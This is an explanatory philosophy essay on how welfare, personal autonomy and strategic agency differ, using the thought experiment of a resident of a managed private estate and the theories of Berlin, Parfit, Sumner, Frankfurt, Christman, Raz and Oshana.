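# The difference between welfare, autonomy and strategic agency

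## Three separate questions about a person's life

Welfare, personal autonomy and strategic agency are three standards for assessing a person's situation, each concerned with a different question. Welfare, also called well-being, is how well a person's life goes for that person. Personal autonomy is directing one's life by values and motives that are one's own. Strategic agency is effective power to set and revise the main terms of one's life, including which options one will have later.

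Welfare and autonomy are standard subjects in moral and political philosophy. "Strategic agency" has a less settled meaning, so this report uses a working definition drawn mainly from development studies, where researchers have tried to say what it means for women to gain power over their lives. The differences between the three matter most when one party looks after another, as when a doctor cares for a patient or a state for its citizens. A good provider can truthfully report that the people in its care are doing well even if they have no say in how they live.

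### The terms

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* defines welfare as what is ultimately good *for* a person, which distinguishes it from other kinds of value. The serenity of a Vermeer painting is good, but it isn't good for the painting. A gift to a development charity may be morally good and help its recipients, but whether it was good for the donor is a separate question. Welfare is broader than health, which is at most one part of it, and broader than the passing contentment people usually mean by happiness. It can also be negative, as in a life of unrelieved agony. The definition leaves open what welfare consists in, which philosophers dispute.

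Personal autonomy concerns where a person's motives come from. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) describes it as the capacity to live by reasons and motives that one takes as one's own, free of manipulative or distorting outside forces. Freedom, on the usual way of dividing the two, is about whether a person can act on her desires; autonomy is about whether the desires are authentically hers to begin with. The term can apply to a whole person or to one corner of her life. An addicted smoker may be autonomous in general and helpless about cigarettes. (Kant's "moral autonomy", the capacity to impose the moral law on oneself, is a separate idea.)

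The nearest source for strategic agency is the economist Naila Kabeer's *Resources, Agency, Achievements* (1999), which describes women's empowerment as the process by which people who lack the ability to make strategic life choices acquire it. Her *Gender equality and women's empowerment* (2005) describes agency, in its positive sense, as the ability to make and act on one's own life choices even when others oppose them. Kabeer has also warned against inferring this ability from a rising standard of living. In remarks reported by BroadAgenda, a University of Canberra publication, she argued that gains in welfare and quality of life are good but do not necessarily challenge anyone's power. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen made a related distinction in his 1984 lectures *Well-Being, Agency and Freedom*, where he held that neither well-being nor agency can subsume the other.

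Political philosophers more often discuss these matters as questions about liberty, in terms that Isaiah Berlin made famous in his Oxford lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958). Berlin separated negative liberty, the area within which a person can act without interference from other people, from positive liberty, which concerns who or what determines that she does one thing rather than another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* (2003) illustrates the difference with a driver. Nobody blocks any road, so she has negative liberty. But a craving for cigarettes controls her route, and the detour to the tobacco shop will probably make her miss a train she cares about, so she lacks positive liberty. Berlin distrusted the positive idea because a ruler who claims to know a person's "real" self can ignore her actual wishes, coerce her, and call the result freedom.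 The legal philosopher Gerald MacCallum objected in 1967 that there is only one concept of liberty. He argued that to call someone free is always to say that she is free *from* some obstacle *to* do or become something, and that defenders of negative and positive liberty disagree about what counts as the person, the obstacle and the goal. Positive liberty covers part of both autonomy and strategic agency, since an addiction and a ruler can both control someone's life, so Berlin's pair does not match those two concepts exactly.

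Nominal freedom is the formal right to choose, regardless of what one can actually bring about. The definition of strategic agency includes the word "effective" to exclude this kind of freedom. *Freedom and Money*, by the political philosopher G. A. Cohen, takes up an old complaint from the left that the poor are "merely formally" free to do many things that no law forbids but that they cannot afford. Isaiah Berlin, Cohen's former teacher, had answered that a person too poor or too ignorant to use their legal rights still has the liberty those rights confer, even if it is nothing to them. Cohen accepted for the sake of argument that only interference by other people reduces freedom, then argued that lack of money exposes a person to such interference. If someone tries to carry a jacket out of a shop without paying, the shopkeeper will try to stop them, and then the state will. This reply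 seems right for goods that other people own and guard, but it is less obviously right for ignorance or feebleness, where there may be nobody interfering. The dispute does not affect judgments about strategic agency, since both sides agree that the person cannot do the thing.

Finally, paternalism is interfering with a person or deciding for her, in place of her own judgement and for her own good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* gives three conditions: one party interferes with another's liberty or autonomy, without her consent, and only because he believes it will improve her welfare or otherwise promote her good. Laws that make motorcyclists wear helmets can fit the description, and so can a doctor who keeps a diagnosis from a patient. The first condition is the hardest to apply. For example, a wife who hides her sleeping pills from a husband she thinks suicidal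 may or may not be limiting his liberty. In a 1972 paper, the philosopher Gerald Dworkin spoke only of interference with liberty of action. *Internal and External Paternalism* uses a broader test that also covers interference with a person's decision-making. This test is more useful here, because a lie can leave someone free to act but distort the judgement she acts on.

### A resident of a private estate

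Imagine a woman who lives on a large private estate that feeds and houses her and treats her when she is ill. She decides whom to see, what to read and when to work, but the managers decide what work is available, where she lives and when the rules change. Nobody has tampered with her tastes or convictions, so what she does with her day reflects what she cares about. By ordinary measures her life is going well and her choices are her own, but she cannot change the terms on which she lives.

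Her welfare falls if the estate loses money and, as a result, the food gets worse, the clinic closes and a painful condition goes untreated. But she still makes decisions from the same values as before, and the managers have the same powers. Better doctors and a larger apartment would raise her welfare, though no number of such improvements would give her a say over where she lives.

In a variation on the clinic example, the managers start to filter her letters and tell her false stories about life outside, until she wants what they would like her to want. She plans her day as before and is just as content, and a visitor would notice no change, but her choices are no longer her own. Her power over the terms of her life is unchanged, because she already had none. It is less clear whether her welfare has fallen. It has not if welfare is contentment, but it has if being deceived is in itself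 bad for a person.

An example in *Human Rights and Capabilities* suggests a subtler change. Sen imagines a young woman, Natasha, who would choose to go out in the evening. If the authorities order her to stay in, she loses both the evening out and the choice. If they order her to go *out*, she does what she would have done anyway, but Sen still counts this as a violation of her freedom, in what he calls its process aspect. Similarly, the managers of the estate might make compulsory the evening walk that the resident already takes. She follows the same path, may enjoy it nearly as much, and keeps her values. But for that hour she is no longer directing her life by them, so the answer to the question about her choices becomes slightly worse, while her meals and the managers' larger powers stay the same.

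The answer to the question about terms would change if she had a charter that a court would enforce. Under it, the managers could not rehouse her without her agreement, the residents would vote on changes to the rules, and each resident would hold enough savings to set up elsewhere. Her room, meals and convictions could all stay the same on the day the charter took effect, but she would have strategic agency, or a good deal more of it. If the managers instead gave her a written right to leave, but she had no money, no transport and nowhere that would take her in, she would gain only nominal freedom. Cohen gives a more everyday example of a poor woman who says she is no longer free to visit her sister in a distant town now that the special bus service has stopped, although no one has forbidden the visit.

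Lacking strategic agency is also different from being treated paternalistically, as the estate example shows. If the managers move the resident to the ground floor without asking because they think the stairs are bad for her, they act paternalistically. If they move her because they want her rooms for guests, they are not acting paternalistically, but she is just as powerless. Even if they never moved her, the decision about where she lives would still be theirs.

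### Difference in meaning, separability and cause

Someone who says that welfare and strategic agency are "different things" may be making a claim about meaning, about whether either can exist without the other, or about causes. People often confuse these claims, which need different kinds of support.

Two notions differ in meaning when answering the question about one does not answer the question about the other. Berlin made this kind of claim when he called "Who governs me?" logically distinct from "How far does government interfere with me?" Keeping such questions separate helps us describe trade-offs accurately. Berlin thought it could be right to give up some freedom for the sake of justice or the love of others, but he refused to describe the sacrifice as a gain in some other sort of freedom. Similarly, managers who abolish the residents' vote and improve the food have made a trade,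 perhaps a good one, but the better food does not give the residents more power.

Two ideas can differ in meaning and still apply to exactly the same cases. "Triangle with equal sides" and "triangle with equal angles" mean different things, yet every triangle that fits one description fits the other. Similarly, someone could believe that acting morally always benefits the person who does it, and morality and benefit would still be distinct ideas.

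The separability claim is that one thing can exist without another. One coherent case is enough to show that this is possible, but only a real case can show that people live that way. Berlin described a liberal-minded despot who allows his subjects wide personal freedom but gives them no part in government. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's discussion of liberty notes that it is logically possible for a free person to be unhappy or an unfree person to be happy. The estate is a case of welfare without strategic agency. A rich and powerful man who is wretched would be a case of the reverse.

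A causal claim is about tendencies. Smoking causes lung cancer, although some smokers never develop it and some non-smokers do. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* (1997), the central idea is that a cause changes the probability of its effect. Write W for a life that goes well and S for strategic agency. The simplest version of the idea is that S tends to cause W when

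P(W | S) > P(W | not S),

that is, when a good life is more likely with strategic agency than without it. Take some invented figures. Of 100 people with strategic agency, 80 live well; of 100 people without it, 40 do. The inequality holds, and there are still 40 people who live well without strategic agency. Only a probability of zero on the right-hand side would rule them out, and a tendency does not require that. This is why the separability claim can be true even if the causal claim is also true.

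The inequality does not prove that strategic agency improves welfare, however. A storm is more likely when a barometer falls, but only because a drop in air pressure causes both. Wealth might similarly give people both comfort and power. Testing for a causal effect requires comparing people who differ in strategic agency but are otherwise alike.

Berlin held a separability claim and allowed for a causal one. He wrote that self-government may on the whole protect civil liberties better than other regimes do, but that there is no necessary connection between the two. John Stuart Mill believed that originality and love of truth could grow only in conditions of freedom. Berlin replied that the link was at best empirical, and cited Mill's critic James Stephen, who found fiery individualism at least as often among the Puritan Calvinists of Scotland and New England, or under military discipline,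 as in freer societies. A few such Calvinists are enough to refute the claim that people need liberty to develop this character. Refuting the weaker claim that liberty encourages it requires showing that it is at least as common without liberty, which is much harder.

The resident's good life does not show that power does nothing for people's welfare, and she could still be living well even if statistics showed that powerful people fare better on average. One can value strategic agency both for itself and for its effects on welfare. *Measuring Women's Empowerment* (Richardson 2018) treats women's ability to make strategic life choices as a goal in its own right that may also improve the well-being of women and their children.

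Some claims that sound causal are about the parts of a person's welfare. A cause has to be distinct from its effect, and a part is not distinct from its whole. Some opponents of paternalism hold that being respected as an independent agent, with the right to decide for oneself, is part of a person's good. If they are right, the managers' control in itself makes the resident's life worse for her, and there is no causal mechanism for an experiment to find. Whether they are right depends on what welfare consists in.

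## Welfare, and whether a life can go well under someone else's control

Most philosophers sort theories of welfare into three kinds, following "What Makes Someone's Life Go Best", an appendix to Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). According to hedonistic theories, the best life for someone is the happiest. According to desire-fulfilment theories, it is the life that best fulfils her desires. According to objective-list theories, certain things are good or bad for people whether or not they want them. If hedonism is true, someone who controls nothing important, such as the resident of the private estate, could do as well as anyone. On the other two theories, whether she could depends on what she wants or on what the list contains.

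### Hedonism and the experience machine

In Jeremy Bentham's version of hedonism, welfare is the balance of pleasure over pain, and more intense or longer-lasting experiences count for more. It makes no difference who arranged the experience. If the managers keep the resident comfortable and her lack of power does not bother her, she can have as much welfare as someone who is completely free.

Parfit doubted that pleasure is a distinctive sensation. Satisfying a thirst, listening to music and knowing that one's child is happy all feel different, and he thought that what they share is that people want them while having them. On the view he called Preference-Hedonism, one state of mind is better for a person than another if she prefers it. Near the end of his life, Freud refused painkillers because he preferred thinking in torment to being confusedly euphoric, so on this view he was better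 off without them. But the view counts only the features of a life that a person can detect by introspection, so a resident who badly wanted to run her own life would do just as well if the managers tricked her into believing that she did.

The best-known objection to such views comes from Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Nozick imagined a machine that could make someone feel that she was writing a great novel or making a friend while she floated in a tank with electrodes on her brain. He expected most people to refuse to plug in for life. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, the argument is that many people care about reality for its own sake, and the best explanation is that contact with reality is good for them in itself. If so, welfare depends on more than how a life feels from the inside.

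As Nozick expected, most students surveyed in Weijers (2013), *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, refused the machine. Of 79 first-year students, 66 (84%) preferred reality, but their reasons sometimes differed from Nozick's. About a third of those who refused ignored some part of the story, for instance by worrying that the machine would break down.

Felipe De Brigard reversed the question in a 2010 paper. He asked three groups of 24 undergraduates to imagine that a stranger comes to the door, tells them their whole life so far has been a computer program, and offers to unplug them. Among those told nothing about their real life, 54% chose to leave the machine, The Chronicle of Higher Education reported. The share was 13% among those told they would wake up in a maximum-security prison, and 50% among those told they would wake up as a multimillionaire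 artist in Monaco.

The Monaco result is surprising. If people refuse Nozick's machine because they value reality, far more than half should leave it for a life that is both real and luxurious. De Brigard attributed the result to status quo bias, an irrational preference for keeping things as they are. *Reality Doesn't Matter* (De Brigard 2025) also mentions risk aversion. *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments* (Weijers 2013) cites evidence of status quo bias from outside philosophy. In experiments, students received either a mug or a chocolate bar at random, and only about 10% accepted a free swap, though about half should have received the item they liked less.

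De Brigard's scenario has the opposite flaw to Nozick's, because status quo bias now favours the machine. Weijers tried to remove the bias by asking about a stranger, Boris, who has unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, and has had nearly all his best experiences in the machine. Of roughly 80 students, 54.5% said that Boris should choose the machine. In *Experience Machine Experiments*, Weijers (2018) breaks the shift from Nozick's version into steps. Tidying the wording raised the share choosing the machine by 16 percentage points, asking about a stranger instead of oneself added 12, and dividing the stranger's past between machine and reality added another 12. The last step, which targets status quo bias most directly, accounts for less than a third of the increase, although choosing for a stranger probably weakens the bias too.

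Some of what looks like bias may be ordinary attachment to other people. In a later survey, Weijers found that 42% of 140 American respondents thought accepting a permanent place in a machine would be best for them. The figure was 68% of 101 respondents in a version where all their family and friends had already gone into machines of their own.

Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, pointed out that someone could think living in reality is good for Boris and still recommend the machine because life there is so much more fun. When Rowland made the two lives equally enjoyable, 73 of 81 respondents chose reality. The survey didn't offer "equally good" as an answer, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers a severe mistake, although only one of the 73 wrote that it made no difference. Choosing reality in this version also means giving up no enjoyment,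 so someone who was 95% sure of hedonism might still choose it in case hedonism is false.

These experiments do not show that hedonism is true, but they make refusal of Nozick's machine much weaker evidence against it than philosophers used to think. They are even less informative about control, because the person in the tank loses her friends and the world as well as control of her life, while the estate's resident keeps both her friends and the world. In an earlier version of Weijers's survey, people in the machine "still made autonomous decisions", and 60% of 124 students chose the machine for Boris. In the later version, which produced the 54.5% figure, it only *felt* as if they did. The drop is what we would expect if people value making their own decisions, but with samples this small it could easily be chance.

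### Desire fulfilment

Desire theorists can answer the experience machine objection, because someone who wants to write a novel does not get what she wants by hallucinating that she has written one. But they must say which desires count. Suppose you meet a stranger with a disease that doctors think is fatal, and you strongly hope he recovers. He does, but you never learn of it. Parfit found it implausible that his recovery makes your life go better, so he considered the Success Theory, on which only desires about one's own life count.

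On the Success Theory, a resident with no wish to govern herself can do as well as anyone, because it makes no difference whether she or the managers bring about what she wants. If she wants to decide where she lives, her lack of power lowers her welfare even if she is deceived about it. She may also have desires that no provider can satisfy for her. Parfit describes an exile who wanted above all to be a successful parent, but whose children's lives go badly because of his mistakes. Nobody else could have fulfilled that desire for him. But wanting to achieve something is different from wanting power over the terms of one's life. The resident could write a novel or bring up children well with no say in the estate's rules.

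A provider could also raise the resident's score by giving her desires that are easy to satisfy. Parfit imagines injecting someone with a drug that is neither pleasant nor painful, but that makes her wake each morning with an intense desire for another dose, which he will always supply. On a "Summative" version of the theory, one adds up the strengths of the desires that come true and subtracts those that do not. Say that her wish not to be an addict has a strength of 100 and each morning's craving a strength of 5. After 21 mornings the total is

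21 × 5 − 100 = 5,

and it keeps rising, so the injections count as a benefit. Parfit thought this implausible and preferred a "Global" version, which includes only preferences about one's whole life or some part of it considered as a whole. She would prefer not to be an addict, so the injections make her life worse.

Global preferences can be the product of a narrow life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an orphan who has trained as a monk from the earliest age and turns down work as a cook or a gardener outside the monastery because he has no conception of what either would be like. Desire theorists can reply that his welfare depends on what he would want if he were fully informed. But a fully informed person can still have strange preferences. John Rawls imagined a brilliant mathematician who knows all her options and wants most of all to count blades of grass.

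### Autonomy as a part of welfare

Anyone who thinks the grass-counter is missing something good, whatever she wants, is close to accepting an objective-list theory. Parfit's examples of good things include knowledge, rational activity, developing one's abilities and being a good parent. The resident could have all of these. His examples of bad things include being manipulated and "being deprived of liberty or dignity". If the managers' power deprives her of liberty, she loses something however good the clinic is. Other philosophers put autonomy itself on the list. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites James Griffin and Connie Rosati as examples, and describes autonomy as living one's own life for oneself in an informed and reflective way.

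From there it is tempting to argue that welfare and control cannot come apart:

1. Autonomy is a part of welfare.
2. Nobody can have a whole without all its parts.
3. So nobody can have welfare without autonomy.
4. People who live under someone else's control lack autonomy.
5. So nobody can have welfare under someone else's control.

Hedonists reject premise 1, and only reflective judgement can settle who is right. But even people who accept premise 1 should doubt premise 2, because welfare comes in degrees and a total can be high when one part of it is low. Suppose we score pleasure, friendship, developed abilities and autonomy from 0 to 10 each. The resident whose managers filter her letters and shape her wants might score 9, 9, 9 and 2, for a total of 29. A lonely, sick man who answers to nobody might score 4, 3, 5 and 10, for a total of 22, so her life goes better than his. She can do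 well, but if premise 1 is true she cannot do as well as the most fortunate free person, because with autonomy at 2 her total cannot exceed 32 out of 40.

The reply assumes that the value of a life is the sum of its parts, which Parfit questioned. He described a composite view on which knowledge or love has little or no value for someone who takes no pleasure in it, and pleasure in many other things has no value either. Autonomy could play a similar role if we treated it as a fraction and multiplied the value of everything else in a life by it. The resident would then get 27 × 0.2 = 5.4 and the lonely man 12 × 1 = 12, which reverses the ranking. This version is hard to believe in full, because treating the pain of a man with advanced dementia is good for him even if he has no autonomy left, and multiplying by zero would make the treatment worthless.

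Premise 4 is also doubtful. The resident in the original example lives by her own values, and it takes a further argument to show that her lack of power undermines her autonomy. (Some relational accounts of autonomy, on which a person's social position can itself deprive her of it, would provide one.)

### Sumner's authentic happiness

The philosopher Wayne Sumner treated autonomy as a condition for welfare rather than a part of it. In *Welfare, Happiness and Ethics* (1996) he held that welfare is authentic happiness, meaning that a person's satisfaction with her life counts only if it is informed and autonomous. *Can I get a little less life satisfaction please* (2023) quotes a remark by the philosopher Valerie Tiberius that Parfit's scheme leaves out life-satisfaction theories like Sumner's.

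Petersen (2008), in *What is it for a Life to go Well (or Badly)?*, sets out the two conditions. The information requirement is that a person's happiness must not rest on false beliefs about parts of her life that clearly matter to her. It addresses the case of a businessman who dies content, unaware that his wife cheated on him, his children were nice to him so they could use the car, and his partner was embezzling from the firm. The autonomy requirement is that happiness must not result from coercion, indoctrination, exploitation or the like. It addresses the case of a contented slave. Both requirements apply only to those capable of meeting them, so animals and small children can have welfare simply by enjoying their lives. This lets Sumner avoid the problem about dementia.

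By these standards, the resident's happiness counts fully toward her welfare as long as she knows how the estate works and her values are her own, but it stops counting once the managers filter her letters. Petersen takes the autonomy requirement to cover interference with how a person forms her values and with her efforts to live by them, so the resident's happiness would also be in doubt if the managers pressured her. Power that they hold but never use does not affect it. Sumner's theory therefore ties welfare to autonomy but allows for a good life without strategic agency.

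Petersen objects that the information requirement has odd results when a false belief is frightening. Suppose a man points a gun at you, says he will kill you on the count of ten, counts to ten and walks away. The gun was a toy, so your terror rested on a false belief. On Sumner's theory, you seem not to have been badly off during the count, which is hard to accept. A defender might apply the requirement only to a person's judgement of her life as a whole and let terror count as bad while it lasts. Petersen also notes that Sumner never said which account of autonomy he had in mind. Bognar (2010) argues in *Authentic Happiness* that Sumner's conditions of authenticity lead him to an extreme form of subjectivism.

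### Adaptive preferences

Sumner's contented slave illustrates a more general problem. If welfare is getting what one wants, or being satisfied with what one has, people with few options can do well by wanting little. Philosophers call a preference adaptive when a person has formed or lowered it to fit her limited options.

Jon Elster gave the classic account of adaptive preferences in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fox who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour. Elster distinguishes the fox, whose preferences change without his awareness, from a Stoic who deliberately trains himself to want less. The estate offers a possible test. If the resident has never cared where she lives, but starts to care as soon as a court-backed charter lets her choose, her earlier indifference was probably adaptation.

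Sen was more concerned with measurement. His examples, which Sumner took over, include the hopeless beggar, the landless labourer and the dominated housewife, who may report that they are satisfied because they have learned to expect little. A government that relied on their reports would conclude that they needed less help than a discontented rich man. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), Martha Nussbaum described malnourished women in Andhra Pradesh who had no reliable clean water and, until a government programme reached them, apparently felt no anger about it. She concluded that policy needs a standard independent of what people want. Elster's account alone would not provide one, since harmless adjustments can also happen unnoticed. A man who goes deaf may gradually turn from music to painting without deciding to, and the change may do him no harm.

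Serene Khader, in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), objected to treating people with adaptive preferences as though they had no real will of their own. A woman who eats last and least may know that she is hungry but have decided to accept it because her husband's family would stop supporting her if she demanded more. An aid worker who sees only a damaged mind will try to change her attitudes when she needs a better alternative. Khader still used the concept for preferences that are incompatible with basic flourishing, that people formed in bad conditions, and that they would probably change in better ones. She wanted outsiders to work with the people concerned to decide what to do.

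Nussbaum and Sen have a good reply to the charge of disrespect. They claim that contentment is a poor measure of how someone is faring, and they can believe this while thinking her entirely competent to run her life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that one can hold a highly élitist theory of welfare and still oppose all paternalism. Taking low expectations at face value also has a drawback, because those who have learned to ask for least will get least. The objection applies more strongly to Sumner. He wrote that people like the beggar and the housewife "have never had the opportunity to form their own values at all", which is probably false of the woman who has weighed her hunger against her family's support.

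## Personal autonomy, or when a person's choices are their own

Sumner made welfare depend on autonomy without saying what makes a person autonomous, which philosophers dispute. Nearly all accept that upbringing, friends and institutions affect how autonomous someone becomes. Baumann (2008) explains in *Reconsidering Relational Autonomy* that they disagree about whether social conditions only cause autonomy or are also part of what it is. If they are only causes, autonomy itself is internal to the person, so someone with almost no power over her circumstances can be fully autonomous, whereas if they are part of autonomy, a person needs some of that power to be autonomous at all.

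### Endorsing one's own desires

Most inner accounts descend from a 1971 paper by the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who observed that people have desires about their own desires. An addict's desire for a drug is a first-order desire. He may also want his desire to stay sober to be the one that moves him to act, which Frankfurt called a second-order volition.

Frankfurt imagined an unwilling addict, who wants to resist his craving but fails, and so acts on a desire he does not want to act on. A "wanton" addict has the same craving and does not care whether he acts on it. Frankfurt thought that animals and small children are wantons. He also thought that a creature without second-order volitions, or desires about which of its desires to act on, is not a person, a view that course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare describe as "a bit stipulative". A third addict is glad to have his craving. T. M.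 Scanlon explains that this willing addict acts freely when he takes the drug but lacks free will, because it is only a coincidence that he acts on the desire he wants to act on. If he changed his mind about the drug, he would take it anyway. In a passage quoted in Pomona College course notes, Frankfurt wrote that such a person may come to see this coincidence as "not his own doing but only a happy chance".

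Gerald Dworkin developed a similar view in the 1970s and 1980s. He saw autonomy as a capacity to reflect critically on one's desires and then accept them or try to change them. Unlike freedom, which concerns particular acts, autonomy in his view concerns a person's life more broadly. He also required that manipulation and similar influences not have distorted the person's reflection, a condition he called procedural independence.

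Neither Frankfurt nor Dworkin restricted what an autonomous person may want, so on their accounts a soldier who wants to obey orders can be as autonomous as an explorer. Reath (1998) notes in *Autonomy, ethical* that on accounts of this type any values are consistent with autonomy, provided the person accepts them on her own.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that identifying with a desire could mean admitting that one has it or approving of it. Admitting to a desire is not enough for autonomy, because an addict can admit to a craving that controls him. Approval seems too strict a requirement, since a man may wish he were less sarcastic and his sarcastic remarks are still his own.

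### The regress and the hypnotist

Suppose a woman wants to please her husband and approves of this desire. If she grew up hearing that good wives please their husbands, her approval may have the same source as the desire. We could ask whether she approves of her approval, but that third attitude may also come from her upbringing, and so may a fourth. The regress objection is that a higher-order attitude is not more truly hers simply because it is about another attitude.

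Frankfurt first replied that a person can end the series by committing herself decisively. He compared her to someone who adds up a column of figures, checks the total and stops. She could go on checking forever, but stopping isn't arbitrary once she is confident that another check would give the same answer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy*, Frankfurt later appealed to satisfaction, an absence of restlessness or resistance towards one's motives. Since satisfaction isn't a further judgement, it doesn't need a higher one to support it.

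Another suggestion is to end the series with a desire that nobody could disown, the desire to govern oneself. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) argues that a desire that motivates everything a person does also motivates the actions in which she fails to govern herself. It therefore cannot distinguish those actions from the ones in which she does govern herself.

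Frankfurt's appeal to satisfaction may stop the regress, but it worsens the problem of manipulation. If a hypnotist gives a woman a new desire together with wholehearted approval of it, she feels no restlessness, so on Frankfurt's account she acts autonomously. Strict defenders of such accounts accept this because they think the origin of a person's attitudes doesn't matter. Most other philosophers think she is clearly not governing herself.

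Hypnosis does not always threaten autonomy. Lecture notes from MIT describe a woman who pays a hypnotist to rid her of the desire for cigarettes. When she later turns one down, she still acts of her own free will. Someone hypnotized without her consent might end up in exactly the same state of mind, but the two women differ in how they got there.

In *Disputing Autonomy*, Anderson (2008) sorts theories by how they deal with the regress. Structural theorists, such as Frankfurt and Michael Bratman, rely on how a person's attitudes fit together. Procedural theorists, such as Dworkin, John Christman and Alfred Mele, add conditions on how she formed those attitudes, so they can exclude attitudes produced by the hypnotist.

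### Christman's historical test

Christman holds that a person is autonomous only if she is competent and her motives are authentic. She is competent if her beliefs and desires do not plainly contradict each other, she is not seriously deceiving herself, and she can carry out her intentions. In 1991 he proposed that a desire is authentic if she did not resist its development while attending to it, or would not have resisted had she paid attention. In later work he asked whether she would feel alienated from the desire if she reflected on how it arose, meaning that she would feel constrained by it and want to repudiate it. The sarcastic man can pass this test without approving of his sarcasm, as long as he does not disown it.

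Baumann gives the example of Hanna and Peter, who are both intensely competitive and may have had the same education and surroundings. When Peter thinks about how he came to be competitive, he feels alienated from the trait. Hanna does not feel alienated from it, so on Christman's account only she is autonomous with respect to her competitiveness.

The test also applies to the resident of the private estate whose managers filtered her letters until she wanted what they would like her to want. Suppose someone gives her the original letters and explains the scheme. If she is horrified and wants to be rid of her new desires, they were not authentically hers. If she is untroubled, they may have been hers, or the managers may have destroyed her ability to be horrified. Christman has two safeguards against this second possibility. Her reflection must be free of influences that disable it, such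 as being denied all education, being punished for curiosity about other ways of living, or being trained for only one role. She must also react the same way in a variety of circumstances, because a single reaction may depend on her mood.

Critics ask how to tell influences that disable reflection from those that merely shape it. Every child absorbs values before she can assess them, but we do not usually think this deprives all adults of autonomy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on personal autonomy says it is very hard to draw the line without assuming an account of autonomy, which the line was meant to provide. Incompatibilists reject the distinction, holding that a person does not govern herself if causes beyond her control fully determine her motives, whether those causes are a hypnotist or her parents. Christman's examples are clear, but many other cases require judgement.

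The philosopher Paul Benson's case of an eighteen-year-old student is harder for Christman. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* describes her as doing well in her studies and having many friends, but feeling bad about herself because she lacks "the right look". She spends a great deal of time and money on her hair, cosmetics and body. Benson argues that the norms of beauty are so ingrained in her that she would not have resisted them even if she had watched herself acquire them. Her desires therefore pass Christman's test, even though the fashion industry seems to have produced them.

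One response is to require more than reflection. Susan Wolf imagined JoJo, the son of a sadistic tyrant, who grows up sharing his father's values completely. She argued that JoJo is not free, because his upbringing has left him unable to tell right from wrong. That seems a plausible reason to blame JoJo less, but his cruelties may still be his own doing. A similar requirement might also go too far in the student's case, since it would let other people overrule her about her own values whenever they judged those values bad enough.

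### Raz on options and independence

A prisoner could meet all of these inner conditions. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the legal philosopher Joseph Raz argued that autonomy also requires suitable circumstances. *The Promotion of Individual Autonomy in Environmental Ethics* (Davradou and Wood, 2000) lists Raz's conditions as appropriate mental abilities, an adequate range of options, and independence.

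Raz used two imaginary cases to explain what an adequate range of options is. The Man in the Pit has fallen into a hole from which he will never escape. He has enough food and, once he gets used to the place, he does not suffer. But he can decide only whether to eat now or later, whether to sleep, and whether to scratch his ear. The Hounded Woman lives on a small desert island with a fierce animal that constantly hunts her. She needs all her intelligence and strength to stay alive and never has a chance to think about anything else.

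In Raz's examples, the man trapped in a pit and the woman hunted by a wild animal may both be of sound mind, but neither has an adequate range of choices. The man's choices are all trivial, and a thousand more decisions about when to scratch would leave him no better off. The woman's choices are all momentous, but they all serve the goal of staying alive, which she can hardly give up. For Raz, an adequate range must include long-term choices that shape a life as well as small everyday ones, and must offer real variety.

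The independence condition rules out coercion and manipulation. Coercion takes away a person's options or attaches threats to them. Manipulation can leave all her options open but distort how she chooses among them. Both subject one person's will to another's, which Raz considered a special wrong even when the victim still has plenty of options. The animal on the island does no wrong of this kind. In its discussion of coercion, *Revisiting Raz on Autonomy* argues that Raz's account of autonomy is deeply relational, perhaps more so than other readers have appreciated.

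Philosophers disagree about how much Raz's conditions demand. Raz thought autonomy is valuable only in the pursuit of good things and that bad options add nothing to it. *Revisiting Raz on Autonomy* considers this view too strong. Wall, in *Autonomy and Options*, argues that some people may need access to immoral options to have an adequate range of options. He also thinks adequacy is so demanding that there is no plausible case for providing it to everyone in society.

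It is also uncertain whether Raz considered options part of autonomy or only something it needs. Khader (2020), in *The Feminist Case Against Relational Autonomy*, notes that Raz at one point suggests they are not part of it. But she thinks his Hounded Woman example seems designed to show what is wrong with accounts that leave options out.

### Oshana's relational account

In *Personal Autonomy in Society* (2006), Marina Oshana argues that an autonomous person has actual power and authority over the choices that matter most to the direction of her life. Such a person must be able to reason and must see herself as fit to run her own life. She also needs what Oshana calls regulative control, the ability to manage the key parts of her life even if other people or institutions try to take control of them. She needs enough resources, and at least one option besides giving up her autonomy. She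 must be able to pursue goals that those with influence over her do not share, without risking reprisals severe enough to stop her. And nobody may make her responsible for other people's needs, except where her role makes that reasonable.

Oshana defends these requirements mainly with examples. A contented slave may not feel alienated from his situation, and so could be autonomous by Christman's standards. Oshana thinks he plainly is not, because he has no power to resist anyone who wants to direct him against his wishes. Her example of a subservient woman is Thomas Hill's Deferential Wife, who buys the clothes her husband prefers, moves to a new city for his career, and tends not to form interests of her own. Oshana says the wife lacks autonomy "not because she wants to be subservient, but because she *is* subservient".

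In another example, a woman under Taliban rule is not allowed to support herself, has no legal custody of her children, and can travel only with permission and a male relative. Oshana denies that the woman is autonomous, even if she embraces this life, because she can carry out her plans only as long as someone else allows it. By contrast, Oshana considers a newly released prisoner autonomous even if he would rather go back to prison, provided that he has the necessary abilities and his circumstances outside allow him to be autonomous.

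Oshana's account can reverse the verdicts on Baumann's competitive pair, Hanna and Peter. If Hanna lives where everyone has to compete and she has no realistic way to leave, she is not autonomous, however comfortable she is with her competitiveness. Peter might be autonomous even though he dislikes being competitive, because Oshana requires a person to acknowledge the central features of his identity but not to be comfortable with them.

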